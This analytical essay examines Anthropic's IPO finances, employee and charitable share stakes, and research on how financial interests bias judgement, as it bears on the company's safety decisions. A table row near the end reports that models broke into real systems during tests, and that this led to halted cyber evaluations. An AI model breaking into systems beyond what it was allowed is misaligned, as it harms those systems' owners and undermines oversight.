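Anthropic also told investors that it may need more financing "sooner than expected", Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reported. If its share price falls, the company must sell more shares to raise the same amount, though a modest fall makes little difference. To raise $50 billion at $83 a share, it would sell about 602 million shares. At $73.85, the lowest price in its first weeks of trading, it would need to sell 677 million, and the extra 75 million are 0.4% of the fully diluted total. The bigger danger is a fall so large that investors won't buy new shares at all. Borrowing would then be difficult too, because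 Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade.

The founders face daily pressure from staff who are paid in shares. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, disclosed in *Form 4* (2026) that he exercised 830,000 options at about $1.30 each on 27 November and sold the shares for $90 to $92. He made about $74 million before tax and kept options on another 11.1 million shares, worth about $1 billion at that day's closing price. Ordinary employees also have large sums at stake. Staff hold about 2.8 billion options and restricted stock units, so a 10% fall from the offering price would cost them about $23 billion. That averages roughly $4.4 million for each of the approximately 5,300 employees Anthropic had at the end of September, although former employees own some of this stock and senior people hold far more than junior ones.

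Employees can't vote against a delayed release, but they can complain or leave, and a rival would gladly hire them. A founder who no longer cared about her own fortune might still hesitate to cost her colleagues a lot of money by delaying a release over a fault she was only fairly sure was dangerous. Her colleagues could also push her toward caution, since some joined Anthropic because of its concern for safety and might resign if it released a model they thought was dangerous.

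## Company and staff giving that also grows with the share price

The share price affects the value of Anthropic employees' charitable gifts as well as their own wealth. About half of employees have promised shares to causes of their choice, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they give. Anthropic has also committed about 5% of its stock to a charitable fund. Together with the founders' pledge, these commitments total nearly 3 billion shares, so a $1 rise in the share price adds roughly $3 billion to their value.

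### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced the fund on 18 October 2026, a month before the listing. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) put its holding at about 847 million Class N shares, which would be worth $70 billion at the offering price. Class N shares carry almost no vote, so the fund will have little say in how Anthropic is run. Vijar Kohli, a software investor, nonetheless objected that Anthropic was "pre-emptively diluting voting rights" and giving influence to whoever runs the fund, Asianet Newsable reported.

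The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Unlike a private foundation, it doesn't have to file public tax returns or pay out 5% of its assets each year, which would be about $3.5 billion at the offering price. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that under this structure "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary".

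An LLC can do things a charity can't, such as paying money to individuals. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said such payments fall into a "gray area" because it is harder to tell how they benefit the public. He also said Anthropic can claim a tax deduction only once the shares move to a public charity, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. That gives the company some reason to transfer them eventually. Until it does, it has in effect only earmarked the shares for charity.

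Anthropic has promised to report on its progress towards its public mission and to give more details of how it will govern the fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Faisal wrote on 21 November that the full governance details were still missing. As the sole owner, Anthropic ultimately controls the fund unless it adopts rules that limit its own power.

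The fund may not use its shares for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. This restriction does not cover the rest of Anthropic, which has donated to Public First Action, a group that campaigns on AI policy. The group wants AI companies to disclose more about their models and supports controls on exports of AI chips. Anthropic argued that these policies would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours". Critics could reply that the company still chose which policies to support.

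It isn't clear that the fund has committed any money yet. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* described a $200 million programme to study AI's effect on workers as the fund's first commitment. The Associated Press treated the $200 million as an earlier company promise, which is probably right, since Anthropic contrasted that money with the "bolder approaches" the fund might take when it announced the fund.

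The fund may receive another 2% of Anthropic's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value. UA.News put the next threshold at about $124.50 a share, 50% above the offering price. On 3 December the shares reached $122.18, within 2% of that threshold.

At $124.50 the fund's existing shares would be worth about $105 billion, and crossing that threshold could bring it another 2% (roughly 340 million shares), worth $42 billion. A director who cared about the fund might therefore be especially reluctant to approve a delay while the price was just below $124.50. But the board decides whether to give the extra shares, so it could refuse above the threshold, and could presumably ask stockholders to approve a larger gift below it. The gift would dilute the other stockholders. Dario Amodei's stake would lose about $0.6 billion, most of it from shares he has already promised to give away.

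### The staff match

Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. It pays the match in Class N shares, and has reserved more than 550 million of them for pledges made before 30 September 2026. KSL reported that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

The three-to-one match is very generous. Suppose an early employee owns a share worth $83 that cost her almost nothing. If she sells it, she keeps about $52 after tax at the combined rate of 37%. If she gives it away, her chosen charity receives $332. Each dollar the charity receives costs her about 16 cents, or less if she can also deduct the gift from her taxable income. She needn't be especially altruistic to accept that offer, so the high participation rate is weaker evidence of the staff's generosity than it might seem.

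The match also makes the share price more important to her charity. If the price rises by $10, a share she keeps gains her $10, and a share she has pledged gains the charity $40. An employee who values a dollar for the charity even half as much as a dollar for herself would have more reason to want a higher price after pledging than before. Pledging also gives her more Class E votes, and so more influence over the trust.

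### Checking the $156 billion estimate

TechCrunch estimated that the listing could send about $156 billion to charity, made up of $80 billion from the fund, $23 billion in staff gifts and $53 billion from the match. This leaves out the founders' pledge, which would bring the total to $283 billion at the same share price. The table shows the amounts recalculated at three share prices, counting only the shares the founders still had after their sale.

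| | Shares | At $83 | At $95 | At $122.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | $80 billion | $103 billion |
| Staff gifts (estimate) | 242 million | $20 billion | $23 billion | $30 billion |
| Company match | 550 million | $46 billion | $52 billion | $67 billion |
| TechCrunch's total | 1,639 million | $136 billion | $156 billion | $200 billion |
| Founders' pledge | 1,339 million | $111 billion | $127 billion | $164 billion |
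| Total | 2,978 million | $247 billion | $283 billion | $364 billion |

The arithmetic works at about $95 a share, which is between the first day's close and the offering price. The figure for staff gifts is the least reliable, because TechCrunch estimated it from the shares that Anthropic had reserved for the match. Employees would have pledged 183 million shares, worth $17 billion at $95, if Anthropic matched every pledge three to one, and 550 million shares, worth $52 billion, if it matched every pledge one to one. The total could therefore be between $150 billion and $185 billion. TechCrunch's figure assumes that about two-thirds of the pledged shares get the higher match.

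Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", according to the Associated Press (2026). The shares in the table are about 16% of the fully diluted total, or 23% of existing shares, so the claim is roughly right, though how close it is depends on what the company counted.

If donors paid out 5% of the $156 billion a year, they would add about $8 billion, or a little over 1%, to the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. Faisal put the $156 billion at about a quarter of the 2025 total, but that compares money donors may spread over decades with a single year's giving.

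### Charities with a stake in the price

Some charities are already spending in anticipation of the money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has secured investment to build a supply chain for mobile phones, because recipients need a phone to be paid. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, partly because it expected others to give much more to this kind of work. Even an organisation that owns no Anthropic shares would suffer if the share price halved after it had hired staff in anticipation of this money.

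Most of these organisations have no influence over when Anthropic releases a model. Their dependence matters to safety decisions mainly because the founders and staff know the charities and their work, and might think of them when considering a costly delay.

Even the trustees, who own no shares, may have some indirect interest in the share price. The trust's chair works in global health, one of the fields most likely to receive the donations. A higher price would not benefit him personally, but it might help pay for work he has spent much of his career on.

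Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that funds research on wild animal welfare, said effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. They learned this from the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. Asking many Anthropic employees for money would protect a charity if one donor lost interest, but not if the share price fell, because all the donors hold the same stock.

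### Can the groups that judge Anthropic stay independent?

TechCrunch's interviews suggested that AI safety research will be one of the main recipients. Suppose a small nonprofit expects $10 million in shares from Anthropic employees, and one of its researchers finds a serious flaw in a Claude model. If publishing the flaw cut the share price by 5%, the nonprofit would lose $500,000 of the expected gift. It might worry more about annoying its donors and losing the whole $10 million. But many of these donors joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they might think better of a nonprofit that found the flaw.

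A nonprofit that sells donated shares the day it receives them no longer has a direct interest in the share price, but the value of the donation it hopes to receive next year still depends on that price.

In May 2024 the leaders of the Ford Foundation and the Omidyar Network, which invests in technology for the public good, announced in Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I.* that their organizations had bought Anthropic shares. They also described the groups they fund to hold AI companies to account. Ford supports the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigned successfully against compulsory facial recognition at the US tax agency, and Omidyar supports Humane Intelligence, which works with companies on the safety of their products. Neither group received Anthropic shares, but both had a funder that would profit if Anthropic did well.

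ImpactAlpha's *How impact investments in Anthropic can strengthen responsible innovation in tech* presented such investments as a way for civil society to influence a company from the inside. That hope was reasonable in a private company, where investors can negotiate, but there is much less reason for it now that Founder LLC casts 50.1% of general votes.

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz did more to separate their own money from their judgement. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. In early 2025 the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", Tuna said in Forbes India's *Change agents*. Forbes estimated the stake was worth $500 million in mid-November 2025. If the nonprofit kept all the shares and their value grew as fast as that of the founders' stakes, they would have been worth between $1.4 billion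 and $2.7 billion at the offering price, depending on which valuation Forbes used in its estimate.

The couple also fund research, policy advocacy and lobbying meant to influence how Anthropic and other developers work. Because the nonprofit can reinvest its gains in philanthropy, their giving still benefits from Anthropic's success, and a critic of the company who applied to them for a grant might reasonably wonder whether this would affect the decision. Selling the shares would remove that doubt, but selling them earlier might have cost their causes more than a billion dollars in growth.

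Evaluators can also refuse payment. METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable AI models are, has said it does not take money from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access and computing credits. Such a rule would not necessarily cover a donation from an individual employee. Under a different arrangement, evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will work inside Anthropic. Anthropic said both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion in this over five years. Accenture has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy, but its planned spending is in dollars, so it doesn't grow with the share price as a gift of shares does.

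Anthropic also makes some smaller grants. Fortune (2026) reported that under Claude Corps, a programme that places paid fellows in nonprofits, the company will give at least 400 organisations free use of Claude and $10,000 each, or about $4 million in cash. A nonprofit might come to rely on the software, but $10,000 is unlikely to stop it from criticising Anthropic.

Other sources provide much less money. Ford, Omidyar and other foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025, with $500 million over five years for work on AI and democracy, education, labour and security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). That is less than 1% of the Public Benefit Fund's value at the offering price. At least two of the foundations had bought Anthropic shares.

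The source of a donor's fortune seems to affect what they support. ABC News' *Foundations seek to advance AI for good* reported in 2023 that technology billionaires tended to fund projects that stressed AI's benefits, while foundations without technology money focused more on its dangers. Anthropic's donors may be an exception because so many of them worry about catastrophe. Wolfolds expects recipients to adapt to what these donors want, since nonprofits "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is".

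### A share for the public or a reason to want a higher price

The argument for the fund is that AI could make a few people extraordinarily rich while others lose their jobs, so the public ought to own part of the gains. Dario Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the main challenge in such a world would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits", according to Fortune (2026). Michael Moody, a professor of philanthropic studies at Indiana University, told The New Indian Express that the fund might be "one of the biggest stories in corporate philanthropy ever". Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment and hoped the fund would support existing nonprofits that work well. But he said he was "not going to get too excited" until he saw evidence of what was happening.

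Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a longstanding critic of the AI industry, was harsher, writing, "Trying to curry public favor while still holding control and resisting disclosure is annoying." David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had put 20% of its equity into an LLC and that "whether it serves the public good remains to be seen". The correct figure is 5%, the fund's share, but his doubt about the structure is similar to Marcus's.

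Elon Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, recommended "giving the shares directly to the public". Divided among about 340 million Americans, the fund's holding would be roughly two and a half shares each, worth a little over $200 at the offering price. That would give the public ownership, which the fund does not. It would also give a billionaire as much as a laid-off warehouse worker, and nothing to poor people abroad.

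When a charity's money depends on a company's value, the company can argue that its growth is good for the world. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, made this argument for his company in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (2025), writing that as the business grew, "so will the nonprofit's resources". He may well be right, but by the same reasoning, anything that lowers the valuation looks like a loss to charity.

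If a delay cut Anthropic's share price by 10% from $83, the fund, the staff's charities and the founders' future gifts would together lose about $25 billion. In a meeting about the delay, an employee could cite that loss instead of her own, and her colleagues might find the charities' loss harder to dismiss. A serious accident would cost the charities more, but it might never happen, while a delay would lower the share price within hours.

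Anthropic seems aware that money could weaken its employees' commitment to safety. Fortune (2026) cited an Axios report that interviewers ask job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate replied, "I would not be happy if the stock went to 0", and talked about doing good while building a lasting business. The question tests whether candidates could accept losing their own money. It might be harder for a candidate who planned to give all her shares to GiveDirectly, because poor families would lose the money too.

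## Research on how people judge when money is promised to others

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on people who have promised most of a fortune to charity and must then make decisions that affect its value. The nearest evidence comes from students and online volunteers who played for a few dollars, and from executives who gave away shares in their own companies. It suggests that even a small stake can bias people's judgement without their noticing. Less solid evidence suggests that people cheat more readily when someone else also gains.

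### Sincere misjudgement

Babcock and Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) reviews experiments they had run with colleagues, based on a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. The researchers assigned each volunteer to play the plaintiff or the defendant, gave both sides the same testimony, and had them bargain over a settlement for small sums of real money. Pairs who couldn't agree got the award a judge had chosen, and both sides paid legal costs. Before bargaining, each volunteer privately guessed the judge's award and earned a bonus for a close guess.

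In one experiment with 94 pairs, half learned which side they were on before they read the testimony. The plaintiffs in this half guessed an award about $18,600 higher than the defendants did, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. The other half learned their side only after reading. Their guesses differed by about $6,900, and 6% of the pairs failed to settle. The bonus gave everyone a reason to guess honestly, so the volunteers presumably believed their own guesses. They seem to have become biased while reading, by giving more weight to the testimony that helped their side.

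Babcock and Loewenstein found a similar pattern in teachers' pay negotiations. They asked unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to their own, since both sides use such comparisons to argue about pay. Teachers in the districts the unions listed earned about 2.4% more than those in the districts the boards listed, a large gap when annual raises averaged under 5%.

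People can also become biased towards someone they work for. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, had volunteers value a company on behalf of its buyer or its seller. The valuations favoured the volunteer's own side even when the researchers rewarded objectivity. The volunteers' private judgements were consistent with their public ones, so the researchers concluded that the volunteers believed what they reported. A founder who gave away every share would still be working on Anthropic's behalf and could have the same bias.

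Moore and Loewenstein (2004) argued in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* that self-interest works automatically and often unconsciously, while working out what one owes to other people takes more thought. If they are right, a dollar of the charities' money should bias a founder's first reading of a test result less than a dollar of her own. This is one of the better arguments that the pledge weakens the influence of the company's valuation on the founders. But it assumes that a founder thinks of the pledged shares as other people's money, and she may not, because she still owns them.

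The volunteers in the lawsuit showed this bias with only a few dollars at stake, so cutting a founder's stake from $20 billion to $4 billion might make little difference to it. The researchers did not test this, because they varied when people learned their side and not how much they could win.

They reduced the bias in another experiment, with 49 pairs, by having some volunteers list the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, against 35% of the others. Anthropic already does something similar when colleagues criticise a draft Risk Report. It can't do what worked in the first experiment, because the chief executive knows that he owns shares before he reads any test result. But the company could ask people without shares to write down their judgement first.

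### Cheating when someone else gains too

Wiltermuth (2011), in *Cheating more when the spoils are split*, ran four experiments. In the most informative one, 262 online participants were given nine scrambled words to solve in order, and they earned money for each until they failed one. They only had to tick the words they had solved. The third word was "taguan", a large flying squirrel, which none of 30 people had solved in an earlier trial, so anyone who claimed to have solved it was almost certainly lying.

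| Who was paid for each word | Participants | Claimed to have solved "taguan" |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, $1 | 30 | 27% |
| The participant, $2 | 67 | 22% |
| The participant, $1, and a stranger, $1 | 60 | 37% |
| The participant, $1, and a friend, $1 | 51 | 43% |
| Only a stranger, $2 | 49 | 16% |

People who shared the money with a stranger cheated more than those who kept all of it, even though they earned half as much per word. Generosity doesn't explain this, because most participants said they would rather have an extra dollar themselves than give it to a friend. Participants cheated least when only the stranger gained. Wiltermuth concluded that people want the money but also want to think of themselves as honest, and that a second beneficiary gives them an excuse. Participants rated cheating as slightly less unethical and less greedy when someone else benefited.

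The comparison with a stranger is statistically fragile. Wiltermuth calculated a 5% probability that so large a gap would arise by luck, but he appears to have counted one fewer cheater among the 67 people paid $2 than his table shows. With the table's figure, the probability would be about 8%. But he got similar results in his other experiments. In one, 112 people searched for pairs of numbers that added up to ten, and those who shared the pay with a stranger claimed an average of 1.14 solutions that did not exist, compared with 0.68 among those who kept it all. In another, with 223 people, 44% of those who kept two-thirds of the money and shared the rest with a stranger cheated, compared with 29% of those who kept everything. Only 32% cheated when the stranger was described as prejudiced against racial minorities, so a beneficiary who seems undeserving may be a weaker excuse for cheating.

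Under the 80% pledge, a founder keeps a fifth of any gain. Wiltermuth tested people who kept all of the money, two-thirds, half or none. A fifth lies between half, where cheating was common, and none, where it was rarest, so the results are consistent with the pledge making cheating either more or less likely. Wiltermuth thought it "entirely possible" that splits more favourable to others would lead to more cheating. He also suggested, without testing it, that sharing might most affect people who see being moral as central to their identity, because they most need an excuse. This probably describes several of Anthropic's founders.

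At the end of the last experiment, most participants could give some of their winnings to a stranger. At most 15% did so in any group. Those who had cheated were no more likely to give, including those who had used another person's gain as an excuse.

### Trouble in the research on dishonesty

The best-known paper on cheating for others' benefit is *Self-Serving Altruism?* (2013) by Francesca Gino, Shahar Ayal and Dan Ariely. Its results resemble Wiltermuth's, but it is weak evidence because other work by Gino and Ariely has been questioned. In 2021 a journal retracted a study of honesty by Gino, Ariely and three colleagues after the blog Data Colada showed that one of its experiments used fabricated data. Ariely had supplied the data but denied fabricating them. A Harvard investigation later found that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers, and the university revoked her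 tenure in 2025. She denies wrongdoing.

Wiltermuth coauthored one of the four papers with Gino, though the findings concerned her conduct. He wrote up the 2011 experiments alone. Like most researchers in the field, he took the idea that people cheat only as much as their self-image allows from a 2008 paper by Ariely, Nina Mazar and On Amir. In one of that paper's experiments, people who had recalled the Ten Commandments cheated less. More than 20 laboratories tried to repeat that experiment in 2018 and found no such effect. Wiltermuth's explanation is therefore less well supported than his counts of who cheated.

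### Lying for a cancer charity

In *Drawing the line somewhere*, Lewis, Bardis and colleagues (2012) tested whether people would lie for a charity, which Wiltermuth did not. They asked 94 students at the University of Bath to roll a die under a cup, look at it through a small hole that only the student could see through, and report the number. The researchers gave each student 10p for reporting a one, 20p for a two and so on up to 60p, and the student put the money in a box for Cancer Research UK.

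A fair die lands on six 17% of the time, but 24.5% of the students reported a six. Since some people who would have lied did roll a six, the researchers estimated that 9% were willing to lie. An earlier study in which participants kept the money had put the figure at 2.5%. But with 94 people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from none to about 20%, so chance could account for the difference. The researchers also pointed out that the earlier participants could win up to $6, and that lying over 60p might have troubled people less.

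In a second part, the students imagined rolling a die three times, with only the first roll counting for payment. When the rolls were one, three and six, a third of the students said they would report a number from one of the later rolls. When all three were ones, 18% said they would lie. Seeing another number, even one that didn't count, made a lie easier to justify. A founder who wanted to release a faulty model could justify it in the same way, by pointing to an earlier version that had passed the same test.

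### Cheating in groups

The largest body of evidence concerns people who cheat together. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 34 studies with 10,923 participants, who could lie to raise their group's earnings without risk of punishment. On a scale from 0% (an honest report) to 100% (the most profitable possible lie), groups averaged about 36%. Published and unpublished studies gave similar results, which suggests that researchers were not withholding studies in which people behaved well. Gino's 2013 paper supplied only 65 of the participants, and leaving out any single experimental condition moved the average by less than one percentage point.

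Partners strongly influenced each other. In the most common task, the first player reported a die roll, and both players earned money if the second reported the same number. When the first player reported a six in every round, 68% of their partners claimed to have matched every roll, compared with 26% of other partners. The seven cofounders have known each other for years and hold equal stakes, so if most of them judged a risk to be tolerable, their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among people who had judged independently.

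Some evidence in the meta-analysis points the other way. Groups lied less, by about 17 percentage points on the scale, when their gain came at the expense of other participants or a charity. A founder who releases a dangerous model puts the public at risk, and she might care more about that harm than about the loss of money to the causes she supports. In all these studies, however, charities appeared only as victims of the lie, so the studies cannot show what people do when a lie helps a charity and hurts someone else.

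### Does a good deed excuse what follows?

Psychologists call it moral licensing when people behave worse after doing something good, as though they had earned the right. In 2001 Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported that after people had the chance to reject openly sexist statements, they were more willing to say that a job suited a man better. If licensing affects founders, one who has promised to give away 80% of her fortune might feel less need to question her motives when she approves a release.

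The evidence for licensing has weakened as more people have tested it. In a 2009 experiment, Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues asked 46 students to write a short story about themselves using either flattering or unflattering words. Those who had praised themselves then offered an average of $1.07 to charity, compared with $5.30 from those who had criticised themselves. Irene Blanken and colleagues failed to repeat the group's findings in three attempts, with 105, 150 and 940 people.

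In 2015 Blanken and two colleagues combined 91 studies of moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing something good, and found a fairly small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Four years later Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected this kind of estimate for journals' tendency to publish positive results. One method gave 0.18 and the other roughly zero. This research gives little support to the claim that the pledge has made Anthropic's founders complacent.

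John List and Fatemeh Momeni (2017) hired more than 1,500 online workers and found that 24% more of them shirked when the employer told them about its charitable giving. Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong (2013) studied 49 large American companies and found that those with a better record of social responsibility later behaved more irresponsibly, especially when the chief executive cared about appearing moral. The second study found only a correlation in a small sample, and a company might increase its good works because it already expects trouble.

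Ayelet Gneezy and colleagues (2012) reported the opposite of licensing among people who did a good deed at their own expense. They went on behaving well, apparently because they had come to see themselves as people who do good. A good deed that cost nothing did not have this effect and could even lead to licensing. If that is right, the pledge should do more for the founders' judgement after they transfer the shares, because so far it has cost them little apart from any shares they have already given.

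### Why donors like a high price

Participants in laboratory studies give away small sums supplied by the experimenter, so executives who donate shares in their own companies are a closer comparison to Anthropic's cofounders. Researchers have found that many of these executives time their gifts suspiciously well.

The timing of a gift of listed shares matters under American tax law because the donor can usually deduct their market value on the day of the gift, whatever she originally paid for them. Suppose an executive gives away shares at $100 each just before bad news cuts the price to $70. At a top rate of 35% for such deductions, she saves $35 of tax a share, compared with $24.50 if she had waited until after the announcement. If the charity sells after the price falls, it gets $70 a share, though the government has in effect subsidised a gift of $100.

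Yermack (2009), in *Deductio' ad absurdum*, studied large gifts of shares by chairmen and chief executives of public companies and found that the gifts often came just before sharp falls in the share price. The pattern was stronger when executives gave to their own family foundations. Reporting delays and seasonal patterns suggested to him that some executives had also backdated gifts by reporting an earlier date when the price was higher.

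Some of this could be innocent. Donors may give more when a rise in their shares makes them feel rich, and many give in December whatever the price. That would explain a rise before the gift but not a fall afterwards, and it wouldn't easily explain why the pattern was stronger for family foundations.

Avci, Schipani, Seyhun and Verstein (2021) found that large shareholders, like executives, gave away shares on average when the price was at its highest in a period of about two years. They thought this was mainly because executives had shared confidential information with these shareholders, and to a lesser extent because of backdating. Seyhun said the price did not fall much after the gifts, and took this as a sign that insiders will behave badly even for modest sums.

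Executives can also hold back bad news until they have given away their shares. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Dark Side of Equity Gifts by Corporate Executives* (2016), an account of research on more than 200,000 gifts, described this practice as "bullet-dodging". For Anthropic, the bad news could be a decision to withdraw a model. A founder planning to transfer shares in May 2027, when the lock-up first loosens, would have a reason to delay announcing such a decision, or perhaps to delay making it. She would not have that reason if she were keeping the shares.

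### Would the founders gain from good timing?

The tax motive is probably much weaker for Anthropic's founders than for the executives in these studies, because the founders have promised so much. Donors can deduct gifts of appreciated shares to a public charity or donor-advised fund only up to 30% of their income in a given year, and can carry the unused part forward for five years. If Dario Amodei sold all the shares he would keep under the pledge at $83 each, his income would be about $3.9 billion and he could deduct roughly $1.2 billion of gifts, but he has promised about $15.8 billion. Most of the pledge would therefore never reduce his tax bill, however high the share price was on the day of the gift.

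A founder could still have an altruistic motive for timing a gift. If a donor-advised fund sells the shares as soon as it gets them, it raises almost 50% more for charity at $122 a share than at $83. A founder who knew that bad news was coming could give early to help the charity, and investors who bought the shares from the fund would bear the loss. Yermack wrote that insider trading law did not cover gifts. The Securities and Exchange Commission has since warned that the law may apply if a donor who knows of bad news expects the charity to sell before the news comes out.

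Before the current two-day deadline, directors and officers could sometimes wait more than a year to report a gift, which made backdating easy. The older studies therefore probably overstate what an executive could get away with now. While the Commission was still considering the deadline, Arya, Mittendorf and Ramanan argued in The NonProfit Times that public charities already restrained donors to some extent, because they sell donated shares quickly and a large gift can push down the price. Private foundations don't have this effect, since the donor usually controls when they sell. Yermack found that family foundations tended to hold donated shares for long periods instead of diversifying, while the chief executive kept voting them.

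The date of a pledge is weaker evidence than the date of a gift that a donor was taking advantage of a high share price, because a promise earns no tax deduction. When Mark Zuckerberg announced his 99% pledge in December 2015, Facebook shares were near a record of about $107, but they have since traded at several times that price. NYU Stern's *Professor David Yermack's research on the relationship between charitable giving and stock* (2015) quoted an article in Inc. magazine that connected the announcement with Yermack's findings. Anthropic's founders announced their pledge in January 2026, when the company was worth less than a quarter of its value at the offering, so the pledge did not come at a peak.

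### From a few dollars to billions

Wiltermuth acknowledged that his stakes were tiny and suggested trying $5,000. An experiment with $16 billion at stake isn't feasible, and the evidence on whether larger stakes make people less honest is mixed. Doubling the pay per word made no clear difference to cheating among Wiltermuth's participants who kept all the money. In some of the group studies that Leib and colleagues combined, each extra dollar the group could earn was associated with 1.3 percentage points more lying, but in others the amount made no difference. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies of individuals and found that people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

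People may lie even less than that outside the laboratory. Leib and colleagues found that groups in laboratories scored 47% on the dishonesty scale, while groups tested in the field scored only 13%. They suggested that people who sign up for paid experiments may care more about money. The founders also face much more scrutiny than someone rolling a die under a cup, since colleagues, trustees and outside reviewers see the evidence for a release. But scrutiny might catch less when a founder wrongly judges a safeguard to be good enough, because no fact contradicts her as plainly as a die roll contradicts a lie about it.

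Studies of executives have realistic stakes. Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, found that companies were more likely to buy back their own shares or announce a takeover when more of the chief executive's shares vested, meaning the executive became free to sell them. The companies' shares did better in the two quarters around the announcement, then worse for two years after a buyback and four years after a takeover. The chief executives also sold their own shares soon after the company had bought. This is evidence that the date when executives become free to sell shares can influence large corporate decisions. Anthropic's founders will first reach such a date in spring 2027.

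People who make a visible sacrifice may still have other financial motives. In *Why Do Some CEOs Work for a One-Dollar Salary?*, Makhija found evidence that such salaries are a ruse to distract attention from other ways the executives enrich themselves at the company's expense. The pledge is only partly comparable, because chief executives who give up a salary often have a fortune in shares, whereas Anthropic's cofounders have promised to give most of theirs away. The comparison would be closer if the cofounders never transferred the shares.

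The founders may also be less typical than the executives in these studies. Leib and colleagues described an experiment that first sorted people by how readily they followed an arbitrary rule. Pairs of rule followers scored 16% on the dishonesty scale, and pairs of rule breakers scored 41%. Nobody has tested the seven cofounders this way. They considered how to give money away long before they had much, which may mean that they are unusually careful about their motives or that they are unusually sure their motives are good. Babcock and Loewenstein's volunteers were sincere too, and they still judged in their own favor.

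## Anthropic's safety decisions compared with its financial interest

In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic made one decision that protected its business and another that endangered it. On 24 February it dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Two days later it refused the Pentagon's terms for a contract, risking far more revenue than the contract was worth. The founders owned the same shares and had made the same pledge on both days, so neither the shares nor the pledge alone can explain why the decisions differed.

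The table lists these and other decisions in order. Each valuation is from the latest funding round, along with any value investors expected at the listing. Most public accounts name only the company as the decision-maker, so the table names a person only where one spoke for the decision.

| Date | Valuation | What the financial interest favoured | Decision | Who decided | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
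| September 2025 | $183 billion | Selling to Chinese-controlled companies | Stopped selling to them | Anthropic | National security |
| 24 February 2026 | $380 billion | Dropping the promise to pause | Dropped it | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and responsible scaling officer | One company pausing alone would not help |
| 26 February 2026 | $380 billion | Accepting the Pentagon's terms | Refused them | Dario Amodei, for the company | Objections to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons |
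| February to June 2026 | $380 billion, then $965 billion | Selling a Mythos-level model to everyone | Gave it only to selected partners | Anthropic | Cyber safeguards not ready |
| 12 June 2026 | $965 billion | Keeping Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on sale | Withdrew both until July | US Commerce Department | National security |
| July and August 2026 | $965 billion | Continuing tests and training | Halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments | Anthropic | Models had broken into real systems during tests |
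| 12 September 2026 | $965 billion (about $2 trillion expected) | Improving models at full speed | Agreed to admit outside evaluators, but tied wider slowing to other companies | Dario Amodei, for the company | Safety work needs time to catch up |
| 26 October 2026 | $965 billion (about $1.5 trillion expected) | Reassuring investors | Told them that slowing must be industry-wide | Anthropic | Risk of falling behind competitors |
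| October 2026, announced 30 November | About $1.5 trillion | Training the next model on time | Delayed it by at least six weeks | Anthropic | Better security and alignment |

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the department asked for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. On 26 February Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" agree, partly because current models are too unreliable to control such weapons. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally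 applies to suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries.

The contract mattered little to a company with annualised revenue of about $14 billion. The designation was a much greater financial threat because defence contractors might have had to stop using Claude. Anthropic's executives told a court that it could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to a timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

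Defence officials argued that a supplier should not decide how the military used a lawful tool. More cynical observers pointed to the publicity, because Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States within days. But Amodei could not have counted on the downloads or the court. Of the decisions in the table, this is the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a large financial risk.

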